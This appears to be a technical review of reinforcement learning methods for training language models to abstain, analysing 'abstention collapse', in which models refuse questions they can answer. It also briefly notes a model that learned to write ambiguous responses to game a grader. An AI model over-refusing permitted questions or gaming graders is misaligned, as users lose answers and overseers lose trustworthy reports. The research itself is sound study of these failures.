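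Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO several times, changing only the reward for abstaining and keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly on all three test sets, and raising the reward further, up to 0, made little consistent difference. A model that maximised expected reward would hardly react to the change from −1 to −0.9, because it would still answer whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards should cause such a jump. In a group with four wrong answers and one abstention, raising the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 moves the abstention's advantage from 0 to +2, and raising the reward further to 0 leaves the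 advantage at +2.

### Normalisation can replace any penalty with 1

The division also cancels the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens once a model has almost stopped answering, so that a typical group contains at most one answer.

When one response in eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions worth 0, the answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about +2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 9 or 100. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the effective answering threshold is 50%. A penalty of 9 should set the threshold at 90%. On a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the average reward for answering is then $0.7 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2.0$, so the model should abstain. But the advantages average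 $0.7 \times 2.65 - 0.3 \times 2.65 = +1.06$, so the update favours answering.

When answers are more common, the intended threshold applies again. For questions with a success rate between 50% and that threshold, the update therefore favours answering while answers are rare and abstaining once they are common. Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate on these questions would settle at a level that depends on the group size rather than the penalty.

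Raising the penalty has a weaker effect than it should, even where the threshold is correct. For a question with a 30% success rate, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 multiplies the average loss from answering by 15. With groups of 256 and a 5% answer rate, the same increase only doubles the push towards abstaining. A developer who wants a more cautious model may therefore see little change from a harsher penalty. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the effect of the penalty's size, but it doesn't prevent collapse.

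### Many questions can share one gate

Che and colleagues' main argument concerns how refusals on hard questions spread to easy ones. They treat the choice to answer or refuse as a gate that opens with probability

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

where $v$ is a number that training can raise or lower. A refusal earns 0. If answering earns $m$ on average, the expected reward is $s \times m$, and training changes $v$ in proportion to

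$$s(1-s)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second comes from the KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which pulls the gate back towards its starting value $v_0$. Both terms are multiplied by $s(1-s)$, which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. The table shows this for a model that starts by answering 88% of the time.

| Chance of answering, $s$ | $s(1-s)$ | Distance from the start, $v_0 - v$ | Pull back to the start, before multiplying by $\beta$ |
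|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 6.6 | 0.065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 11.2 | 0.0011 |

Here the KL penalty's pull almost disappears as the model moves away from its starting behaviour, because the distance grows slowly while $s(1-s)$ falls fast. The penalty for refusing everything is also small. For this model the KL divergence is only 2.1, which lowers the reward by about 0.002 at a common setting of $\beta = 0.001$, while a right answer earns 1.

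None of this would matter if each question had its own gate. Che and colleagues show that a separate gate closes only on questions where answering loses reward on average, apart from a few very near the threshold. With a shared gate, some questions push it shut while others push it open. For example, a training set might have four hard questions for every easy one, with the model succeeding on 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 82%. Answering a hard question loses about 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains about 0.7. Since there are four times as many hard questions, together they push the gate shut about 17 times as hard as the easy ones push it open.

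In this model, the collapse occurs only if answering every question loses reward on average, the questions share a gate whose input has a limited range, and refusing is a separate action available during training. The limited range matters because it restricts how differently the gate can treat easy and hard questions.

While the gate closes, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. On a plot, this looks like ordinary learning with diminishing returns. The theory also predicts that the easy questions eventually reopen the gate, but this can take much longer than a normal training run.

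### In a live run, refusal took over within ten steps

To test the theory on real models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA with the penalty of 4.5. Of these questions, 80% had a success rate of 15–35%, and 20% had a success rate of at least 90%. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and refusing ended the response. This let the researchers read the exact probability of answering each question instead of estimating it from samples. They trained with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused the collapse.

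They then tracked 500 high-accuracy questions that were not in the training data. In each of three runs, the median probability that the model would attempt an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, and by step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right. The researchers sampled 256 forced answers to each question at several checkpoints. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, they could be statistically confident that the success rate stayed above the 82% threshold throughout.

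A control experiment showed that the low-accuracy questions caused the collapse. The researchers repeated the training with the same random choices and KL penalty, but set the reward's advantages to zero on those questions. In all three repeats, the median probability of answering the 500 questions was 1.000 at every measurement. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

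A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version partly recovered. This model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could get right when the prompt let it refuse. It collapsed into refusal by step 10, and its chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it began to answer again. The median probability of answering a test question rose to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions. In the control run for this model, the median rose from 0.56 to 0.93 in ten steps and then to 1.0.

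### Signs that a run is collapsing

A developer can check for one of the conditions before training starts by making the model answer every training question. If its accuracy is below the answering threshold, answering everything earns less reward than abstaining. A model with 39% accuracy would fail this check if the rewards were 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which set the threshold at 50%. It would pass if they were 1, 0.1 and 0, which set the threshold at 10%. Models often fail on hard factual questions. Only three of more than 36 models gave more right than wrong answers when the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in 2025, according to Che and colleagues.

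Once the run is under way, these measurements help to distinguish useful abstention from collapse:

| Measurement | The model is learning when to abstain | Refusal is taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on questions the starting model usually got right | Stays high | Falls along with coverage on hard questions |
| Average reward | Can rise above what an abstention earns | Approaches what an abstention earns and levels off |
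| Groups in which the model withheld every answer | Mostly on hard questions | On easy questions too, and soon in most groups |
| Accuracy when the model has to answer | Slightly higher than when it may abstain | Much higher than when it may abstain |

Coverage on the easy questions gives the earliest warning. Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 or 100 steps, which is reasonable for most purposes, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed in ten steps. It's safer to calculate coverage at every step, using the responses already sampled for training.

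Whether the average reward rises or falls as refusal takes over depends on the reward scheme. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, a model that gets 25% right and 75% wrong averages −0.5, so refusing everything raises its reward to 0. If those rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, the same model averages 0.25, and refusing everything lowers its reward to 0.1. In both cases the curve ends at the reward for an abstention, so that value is worth marking on the plot. The rise can also be too quick to see. In one of Che and colleagues' three runs, the model had collapsed before the end of the first period over which they measured the reward.

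Groups with identical rewards are a late sign that refusal is taking over. If the model answers half the time, it withholds all eight responses in 0.4% of groups. The share is 43% when it answers 10% of the time and 92% when it answers 1% of the time. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so by the time these groups dominate the batch, little training signal remains to reverse the collapse. They should be counted separately from groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, since those also have identical rewards.

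Dynamic sampling can hide this sign because it removes such groups before the update. A developer who uses it should count the discarded groups or track how many responses it takes to fill a batch. Dynamic sampling also doesn't prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues prove that discarding these groups leaves the expected push from the reward unchanged for each response sampled, so the model collapses in fewer steps but after the same amount of sampling.

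A collapsed model may refuse even when told to answer, so comparing accuracy may require forcing its first token. A test can also overstate the collapse if it always takes the model's most probable first token. Coverage on a question then switches from 100% to 0% as the chance of answering drops below one half, so the test can show a total collapse while the model still samples many answers during training.

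### Some three-way rewards do not cause collapse

Several of the models trained with three-way rewards kept answering. MiMo still answered about three-quarters of TriviaQA questions. In Zhang and colleagues' main TruthRL runs, which used three models and three sets of questions, the share of questions answered ranged from 19% to 92%.

Che and colleagues offer three explanations for such results. TruthRL and TIAR use a penalty of 1, so an effective penalty of 1 makes no difference. Their training data, which may include retrieved documents, may be easy enough that answering everything doesn't lose reward. A rising average reward is not evidence against collapse, because the average also rises as a model moves towards total refusal.

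The second explanation fits MiMo, whose accuracy on TriviaQA was already well above its 10% threshold before training. The third is less convincing where researchers measured coverage directly.

Zhang and colleagues' results on PopQA, where their models had no documents, are harder to reconcile with the theory. Even on the 37% of questions where the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was most confident, 53% of its answers were wrong, so answering everything would almost certainly have lost reward under TruthRL's scheme. Yet after eight passes through the data, or about 310 batches, the trained model still answered 20% of the questions, and only 29% of those answers were wrong. It was very cautious but could often distinguish questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't, which suggests that its gate was more flexible than the theory's. The smaller penalty probably also helped.

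Zeng and colleagues trained two models on mathematics with GRPO, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for admitting uncertainty. When the reward for uncertainty was 0.5 or 0.8, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came to abstain on every training problem. Qwen3-8B hardly ever abstained at any of the rewards they tried. Before training, Llama got about 19% of the mathematics test problems right and Qwen got 75%, so most of these results match the condition about average accuracy. The exception is Qwen with a reward of 0.8, which didn't learn to abstain even though the reward was higher than its test accuracy. The training problems may have been easier than the tests, or Qwen may have abstained too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

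On the MATH-500 test, the shares for Llama follow from the precision and F-scores that the paper reports:

| Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Withheld (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| 0.2 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 71.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 5.5 |

The hallucination rate falls in every row, and the model with the lowest rate refuses nearly everything. Even with a reward of 0.2, the model withheld 30.5% of its answers but its risk rose from 54% to 59%, so withholding answers at random would have been better.

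The search agent in *To Answer or to Abstain* doesn't fit neatly either. It came to refuse nearly everything when refusing earned a reward of 0.05, even though its success rate without that reward was far above the threshold. Perhaps it was almost never right early in training, when groups without a right answer would have pushed it hardest towards refusing.

Che and colleagues' experiment also has limits. They built the training mixture to meet the condition for collapse and used a harsh penalty. The two-symbol choice resembles the gate in their theory more closely than an ordinary refusal does, since most models can reason first and word a refusal in many ways. They tested only Qwen2.5 models on short factual questions, and the late recovery comes from one run. Their proofs don't fully cover a standard language model, in which answers and refusals share parameters, although the live runs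 show that such a model can collapse. They checked the claim about effective penalties only by calculation and by training a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen model. There, as predicted, the push on rare answers was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

The experiment shows that a model can lose nearly all its coverage in ten steps while keeping its knowledge, but not how often this happens under the milder rewards that most developers use.

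### TIAR and UCPO change the advantage of abstaining

Both TIAR and UCPO adjust how strongly each group pushes the model to abstain. TIAR does so with its added term, $1 - 2\hat p$, based on the success rate $\hat p$ of the group's attempts. UCPO calculates the advantages differently:

1. It sets the abstentions aside and normalises the rewards of the right and wrong answers among themselves.
2. It gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor $\gamma$.
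3. It discards any group that doesn't contain at least one right answer and one wrong one.

If $T$, $U$ and $F$ are the right, withheld and wrong shares of the group, the factor is

$$\gamma = \frac{F}{U+F}(1-U) - \frac{T}{T+F}\,U$$

The first term encourages abstaining when the model makes many errors and rarely abstains. The second discourages it when the model abstains a lot although its attempts are often right. The table applies the basic formulas to several groups of eight. (In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues also smoothed the estimates over the batch, because eight responses give a noisy picture.)

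| Right, wrong, withheld | Advantage of abstaining, TruthRL | TIAR | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 2 | +1.73 | +2.73 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 2 | +0.71 | +1.37 | +1.10 |
| 5, 1, 2 | −0.71 | −1.37 | +0.02 |
| 1, 1, 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.34 |
| 0, 1, 7 | +0.38 | +1.38 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TIAR's stronger push helps keep the model answering easy questions but adds to the pressure to refuse hard ones. Pan and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence on whether TIAR prevents collapse, because they trained for only 20 steps and the TruthRL model they compared it with didn't collapse either. Cutting the strength of the adjustment to 0.3 made both accuracy and abstention much worse, while strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 all worked reasonably well. They ran each setting only once, so this odd pattern may be better evidence that training is unstable than of which strength is best.

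UCPO addresses collapse more directly. It ignores the groups that push TruthRL hardest towards refusing, those in which every attempt is wrong, and it discourages abstaining when refusals crowd out answers. On MATH-500, the UCPO version of Llama answered 45.3% of questions correctly, almost the same as before training, and withheld answers to 25.7%. Across all five mathematics tests, it withheld an average of 39%. When Zeng and colleagues removed the adjustable factor, it withheld 80%, so the factor seems to be mainly what prevents collapse.

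UCPO also tries to correct what Zeng and colleagues see as the opposite fault, that ordinary GRPO punishes abstentions on questions the model usually gets right. The reward should do this if every response has the same chance of success. Their objection makes more sense when that chance varies, because "I don't know" may be the best way to finish a line of reasoning that has reached a dead end, even if the other seven responses found the answer.

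UCPO did less well in Zhang and colleagues' independent test on factual questions. On average across three models and three question sets, it answered 41% of the questions, compared with 56% for TruthRL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with UCPO answered only 15% of NaturalQuestions. UCPO's average risk was 32%, while a confidence filter on the untrained models had a risk of about 25% at the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method. They also trained on factual questions instead of mathematics, and UCPO may need different settings there. Even so, the adjustable factor did not reliably keep coverage high.

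Neither method can recover a model that has collapsed into always abstaining, because a group of eight abstentions gives no training signal under either. UCPO needs at least one right and one wrong answer in a group. When the model answers only 5% of the time, fewer than 6% of groups contain at least two answers, whether right or wrong.

Che and colleagues consider changes to the KL penalty instead. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, doesn't help because it fades along with the reward's gradient. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would help in theory, because the penalty would grow without limit as the model stops answering. In simulations, they also replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on changes to the gate's parameters. Coverage recovered to near the ideal level when the model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones was moderate or strong, but stayed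 at zero when it was weak. They favour removing the option to abstain from training and having the model report its confidence instead.

Whichever method a developer uses, restarting a collapsing run from a checkpoint with healthy coverage usually takes less compute than waiting for the run to recover. The 7-billion-parameter model needed more than 6,000 steps to start answering again, and the smaller model hadn't recovered after 8,000.

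## Choose the order of answer training and abstention training

A model that learns to refuse too early can stop producing the right answers that a reward would reinforce. A model that learns only to answer can stop producing refusals, and a later reward for abstaining then has nothing to reinforce. Training both at once, as TruthRL does, risks too much refusal, so researchers have tried other orders:

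- Teach the model to refuse from examples, then start reinforcement learning.
- Train it to answer first, then reward it for abstaining where it still fails.
- Start with a lenient reward and tighten it once the model answers better.
- Train it only to answer, and withhold doubtful answers with a separate filter.

### Teach refusals first if the model almost never abstains

GRPO can reinforce an abstention only if the model samples one. If a model abstains in 2% of its responses, about 15% of groups of eight responses contain at least one abstention. At 0.03%, only about one group in 400 does.

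Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) ran into this problem with IBM's small model Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and open-ended mathematics problems (MATH), with prompts that told the model to answer only if it was certain. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 6.6% of the medical questions, where that was a listed option, and to 0.03% of the mathematics problems, where it had to write the phrase itself.

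They compared GRPO alone with two versions that fine-tuned the model on refusals first. One version replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". The other, based on R-Tuning, did so only for questions that the model had got wrong. In all of them, GRPO then paid 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and something in between for abstaining. These are the results for mathematics:

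| Training | Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Withheld (%) | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 54 |
| GRPO alone | −0.25 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 34 |
| Random refusals, then GRPO | −0.5 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 43 |
| Refusals on missed questions, then GRPO | −0.5 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 | 61 |

The model trained with GRPO alone never learned to abstain. Both versions with refusal examples did, even though they received a smaller reward for abstaining. Jha and colleagues regard the random version as fairly successful because it made half as many errors as the untrained model and lost only about 11 points of accuracy.

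The random version compares less well with GRPO alone. Its rate of withholding was 39 percentage points higher, and on balance 31 of those points came from right answers and only 8 from wrong ones. The answers it still gave were no more reliable, with a risk of 43% against 34% for GRPO alone. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this difference in risk could be due to chance, but the loss of accuracy is too large for that.

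Most of the loss probably came from the fine-tuning. When Jha and colleagues lowered the reward for abstaining to −0.95, the model that had learned to refuse missed questions withheld only 5.4% of its answers, but it got 25.2% of the problems right, compared with 46% for the untrained model. So the model had become worse at mathematics as well as more cautious. The researchers attribute this to the number of refusals, which made up about 60% of this model's responses after fine-tuning. They suggest using a smaller share but did not test one. Training only the attention layers might also limit the damage, since it taught Kaplan and colleagues' model a new format while leaving most of its facts intact, but they did not try it with refusals.

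On the medical questions, where Granite already abstained sometimes, refusal examples weren't necessary and the greater risk was that it would abstain too often. With GRPO alone, Granite withheld no answers when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, 7% at −0.25, 78% at 0 and all of them at 0.3. The larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct was less sensitive to the reward and withheld 41% at 0.3.

*Abstain-R1* supports the same conclusion. Its model abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions before training, so about 55% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one abstention, and it learned to abstain with GRPO alone. A developer should therefore sample the model and count its abstentions before deciding whether to fine-tune. If it abstains in a few per cent of its responses, the reward can usually raise that rate without fine-tuning.

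### Train answers first, but keep some abstentions

KARL reverses the order. Gao and colleagues designed it after tracking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through early training on NaturalQuestions in a pilot study. With a binary reward, abstentions soon disappeared and accuracy rose steadily. With TruthRL's three-way reward, abstentions rose sharply and accuracy fell. This happened at every batch size they tried, and with 64 questions per batch the model ended up refusing every question.

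To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sampled groups of eight responses from two untrained models on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. Only groups that mix abstentions with answers could change how often the model abstains. Most of these contained no right answer, so the early updates overwhelmingly favoured refusing. The researchers call this the abstention trap.

Their own reward depends on whether the group contains a right answer:

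| Group | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | +1 | −1 |

KARL's reward and TruthRL's give abstentions the same advantage unless the group includes a right answer. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, TruthRL gives each abstention an advantage of +0.71, while KARL gives it −0.38, which is also what KARL gives a wrong answer.

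This reward alone would still push the model towards refusing early on, so KARL adds a stage before it:

1. For the first half of training, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Groups without a right answer then have no effect on the model. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps some abstentions alive.
2. For the second half of training, all the questions use KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

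The results for Llama on NaturalQuestions show what each stage contributes.

| Training | Right (%) | Withheld (%) | Wrong (%) | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 58.8 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 24.8 |
| KARL's reward from the start | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 |
| First-stage mixture throughout | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
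| Binary reward, then KARL's reward | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 28.1 |

The best evidence for training answers first is the comparison between KARL and the run that used KARL's reward from the start. Their risks are almost identical, but KARL answered 59.4% of the questions and the other run only 50.0%. Correct answers account for a net 6.7 points of that 9.4-point difference.

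The second stage reduces correct answers as well as wrong ones. Compared with the run that kept the first-stage mixture throughout, KARL's accuracy was 7.9 points lower and its rate of wrong answers was 14.7 points lower. About 65% of the newly withheld answers would therefore have been wrong, compared with 38% if the model had withheld answers at random, so it chose fairly well. Switching to the second stage later preserved more accuracy but left more errors. When the first stage took up three-quarters of training, the model got 43.9% right and 24.0% wrong.

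A purely binary first stage fails because the model stops abstaining, so the second stage has no abstentions to reward and the final model still answers everything. The other settings gave little warning of this. As Gao and colleagues raised the share of questions with a binary reward from 25% to 50% and then 75%, the final abstention rate rose from 35.5% to 40.6% and then 47.0%, but at 100% it was zero. A developer who plans to switch rewards should confirm that the model still samples abstentions just before the switch. If it doesn't, the developer could add a few refusal examples, although the paper doesn't test this fix.

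KARL's test for whether the model can answer a question is also lenient. If the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly, a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. In more than half of such groups, the reward counts an abstention as a mistake even though the model gets the question wrong 90% of the time.

That doesn't mean the reward favours answering at 10%. Suppose the other seven responses all attempt an answer, each with probability $p$ of being right. Abstaining earns +1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise, while answering earns +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise. Leaving aside the normalisation, answering is better when

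$$p > (1-p)^7$$

which holds above about 20%. If only three of the others attempt an answer, the exponent is 3 and the threshold rises to about 32%. So KARL's answering threshold is lower than TruthRL's 50% while the model is answering freely, but it climbs as the model abstains more. A developer who needs a high threshold, for medical questions perhaps, would have to change the rule, for instance by requiring several right answers in a group.

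KARL also caused fewer refusals than TruthRL on other kinds of task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the TruthRL version of Llama withheld 28.1% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. The KARL version withheld 11.3% and got 62.5% right. However, KARL's inventors made these comparisons themselves, and most settings seem to rest on one run.

Gao and colleagues searched each response for abstention phrases first and sent only the remaining responses to a language model grader. This procedure is worth copying under any reward that distinguishes right, wrong and withheld answers. They adopted it because, when one language model made all three judgments, the trained model learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't.

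### Start with a lenient reward and tighten it

A developer can also reward answers and abstentions throughout but postpone the heavy penalty for errors. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain why the timing could matter. When a model's success rate is below the answering threshold, the updates make answers rarer. But training can also improve the answers, and if the success rate rises above the threshold before answers become too rare, the updates start to favour answering.

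The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and an abstention earned 0. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 70.1% of the training problems right, so any penalty above about 2.3 for a wrong answer should have made abstaining earn more reward on average than answering. The penalties below are calculated from the payoff ratios the researchers report.

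| Penalty for a wrong answer | Success rate needed | Average reward for answering at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 75% | −0.2 | Kept answering (one run) |
| About 9 | 90% | −2.0 | Stopped answering (two runs) |

With the smaller penalty, the model needed to improve by only 5 points and the push towards refusing was a tenth as strong, so it improved enough before it learned to refuse. With the larger penalty, it needed to improve by 20 points and learned to refuse first.

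A single surviving run can't show that improvement saved the model. Stronger evidence comes from a logic task in a language called Datalog, where the model reads some facts and rules and says whether a given conclusion follows. The model gets a guaranteed reward for claiming that it follows, even without a proof. It gets a reward for saying that the conclusion doesn't follow only if it also lists everything that does, and a program checks the list. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the unproved claim is a bluff. Like "I don't know" in factuality training, it always earns the same reward and takes no skill.

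Bottman and Oblomkov compared this reward with a random one, given at the model's initial success rate whether or not the list was correct. The two rewards had the same average at the start, but only the checked reward increased if the model produced correct lists more often. In nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five of the checked runs recovered or stayed honest, two ended in between and two collapsed, while all nine random-reward runs collapsed.

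This suggests training with a generous reward until the model's success rate exceeds the stricter reward's threshold, and only then switching to the stricter reward. The table shows how often the model gave the honest verdict on conclusions that didn't follow, with and without a generous phase before the strict one.

| Task | Training | Lowest (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step proofs | Strict from the start (four runs) | 6–48 | 68–85 |
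| Two-step proofs | Generous for 100 steps, then strict (one run) | 89 | 99 |
| Three-step proofs | Strict from the start (three runs) | 4–15 | 20–47 |
| Three-step proofs | Generous for 200 steps, then strict (three runs) | 67–80 | 78–82 |

The generous phase clearly helped, but it also gave those models more training in total. One control run separates the two effects by using the lottery during the generous phase on two-step proofs. The model's success rate didn't improve, and after the switch its honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. At least in that run, extra training steps were less useful when they didn't improve the model's answers.

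The schedule has been tested only on logic tasks. A model can get better at logic problems it has never seen, but improvement in factual recall is limited by the facts the model has stored. Llama got about 41% of its attempts right on NaturalQuestions before training and 56% after training with a binary reward. By the rule above, a developer could then raise the penalty to 1, which requires a 50% success rate, but not to 3. On SimpleQA, where small models get a few per cent right, a generous phase seems unlikely to bring them to either threshold.

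The other difference is what counts as success. In the mathematics runs, success meant that the model kept answering, and in the logic runs it meant that bluffs disappeared. A factuality developer wants the model to keep abstaining when it should. A lenient phase that gives no reward for abstaining could eliminate these abstentions entirely, as KARL's purely binary first stage did. The lenient reward should therefore be slightly higher for an abstention than for a wrong answer.

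Too generous a reward can also affect how a model responds to other questions. In a related experiment, two models judged whether programs were buggy, and the reward for finding a bug varied. At a moderate reward, they still judged 78–79% of the correct programs correct, but at the highest, they called about half of them buggy. A generous reward for answering might similarly lead a model to answer unanswerable questions, even though it could detect them before, so it's worth including some in the checks.

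A fixed switching point may be unnecessary. Bottman and Oblomkov describe concurrent work by Arora and colleagues that keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the model's running success rate, so the reward tightens automatically as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov's own formula assumes that GRPO subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing by it moves the threshold, so a developer who does this should rely on measured coverage rather than the formula alone.

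### Train only the answers and filter them afterwards

A developer might leave abstentions out of training if they are easy to lose and hard to control. Zhang and colleagues do this in Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). They use GRPO to train the model to answer every question, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A filter then withholds answers with low confidence.

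They tested four confidence estimators, of which these two worked best:

- **Semantic entropy** samples ten more answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. The more evenly the answers spread over different meanings, the lower the confidence.
- **A probe** reads the model's internal state at the end of its answer. It learns from the model's own answers to training questions, each marked right or wrong.

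Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without documents. For each rival method, they trained the same starting model on the same questions, then adjusted their own filter to match that method's coverage. The table gives the average risk across the nine model-dataset pairs, with the probe as the filter.

| Rival method | Its risk (%) | Filter on the untrained model (%) | TAPS (%) |
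|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

The risks in different rows aren't comparable, because each rival method answered a different share of the questions. Without answer training, the filter beat R-Tuning and UCPO but not TruthRL. With answer training, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 points lower than the three versions of TruthRL and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

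That lead comes from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models that its makers trained to reason, where TAPS was 5.1 points better. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse. The 27 comparisons also cover only nine combinations, each with three similar versions of TruthRL. The filter seems to roughly match abstention training on ordinary models and may beat it on reasoning models.

Its clearer advantage is control over how often the model answers. By moving the threshold, a developer can have one TAPS model answer 90% of questions for one user and 50% for another. TruthRL needs a new training run for each setting, and even then its three abstention rewards changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations.

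TAPS can also be roughly compared with KARL, since both papers report results for Llama and Qwen2.5 on NaturalQuestions. With Llama, KARL answered 59.4% of the questions with a risk of 28.1%, and TAPS answered 57.2% with a risk of 28.3%. With Qwen, KARL answered 50.5% with a risk of 47.9%, and TAPS answered almost the same share with a risk of 38.6%. But Zhang and colleagues let the models reason before answering and excluded unreadable responses, while Gao and colleagues trained them to answer directly, so some of the difference on Qwen may come from the setup.

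Answer training made all three models more accurate, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often weakened the signals that show when an answer is wrong, especially in Llama. On NaturalQuestions, at the same coverage as R-Tuning, Llama's risk with semantic entropy rose from 32.1% to 34.8% after answer training, even though the model could answer more questions correctly. With the probe, risk fell from 31.5% to 28.3%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model and credit this for the probe's stability. They did not report results for a probe fitted before training, but training changes the internal state that the probe reads, so a developer should refit the probe after every round of training and reset the threshold on new questions.

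A filter also has drawbacks that a trained refusal doesn't. Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers per question. A probe takes little compute but requires access to the model's internal state, which most commercial services don't offer. The model itself never outputs "I don't know", so anyone who copies its parameters without the filter gets a model that answers everything. Filtering long answers is also a problem, because withholding a whole biography over one doubtful date would discard the rest.

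Zhang and colleagues combined the approaches by adding a probe to Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training. At low coverage, the combination sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS. But the probe can't restore answers that the model has refused to give, so the combination couldn't answer more questions than TruthRL alone.

### Train the model to report its confidence

The confidence rating can also come from the model, as Che and colleagues propose to remedy abstention collapse. The model answers every question and rates how likely its answer is to be right. The developer trains both the answers and the ratings, then shows users only the answers whose rating meets a threshold.

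The confidence earns a Brier score. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

A model gets the highest average score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.79, while stating 90% gives 0.43.

A model could earn a perfect 1 on this score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, so Che and colleagues add a reward for correctness. If a correct answer adds 1 and the model states its true chance $q$ of being right, the total is $1 + q^2$ on average. Answers that are more likely to be right therefore earn more, and a deliberately wrong answer earns less than an honest attempt.

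The method avoids the collapse because the model never has the option to stop answering. When a model learns to abstain as an action, the training signal towards answering weakens as answers become rare. The signal on a stated confidence is $2(q - c)$, which is strongest when the stated confidence is furthest from the true value, so a model that wrongly states 0% for everything still gets a clear signal to correct itself. In Che and colleagues' experiments with language models, this training raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

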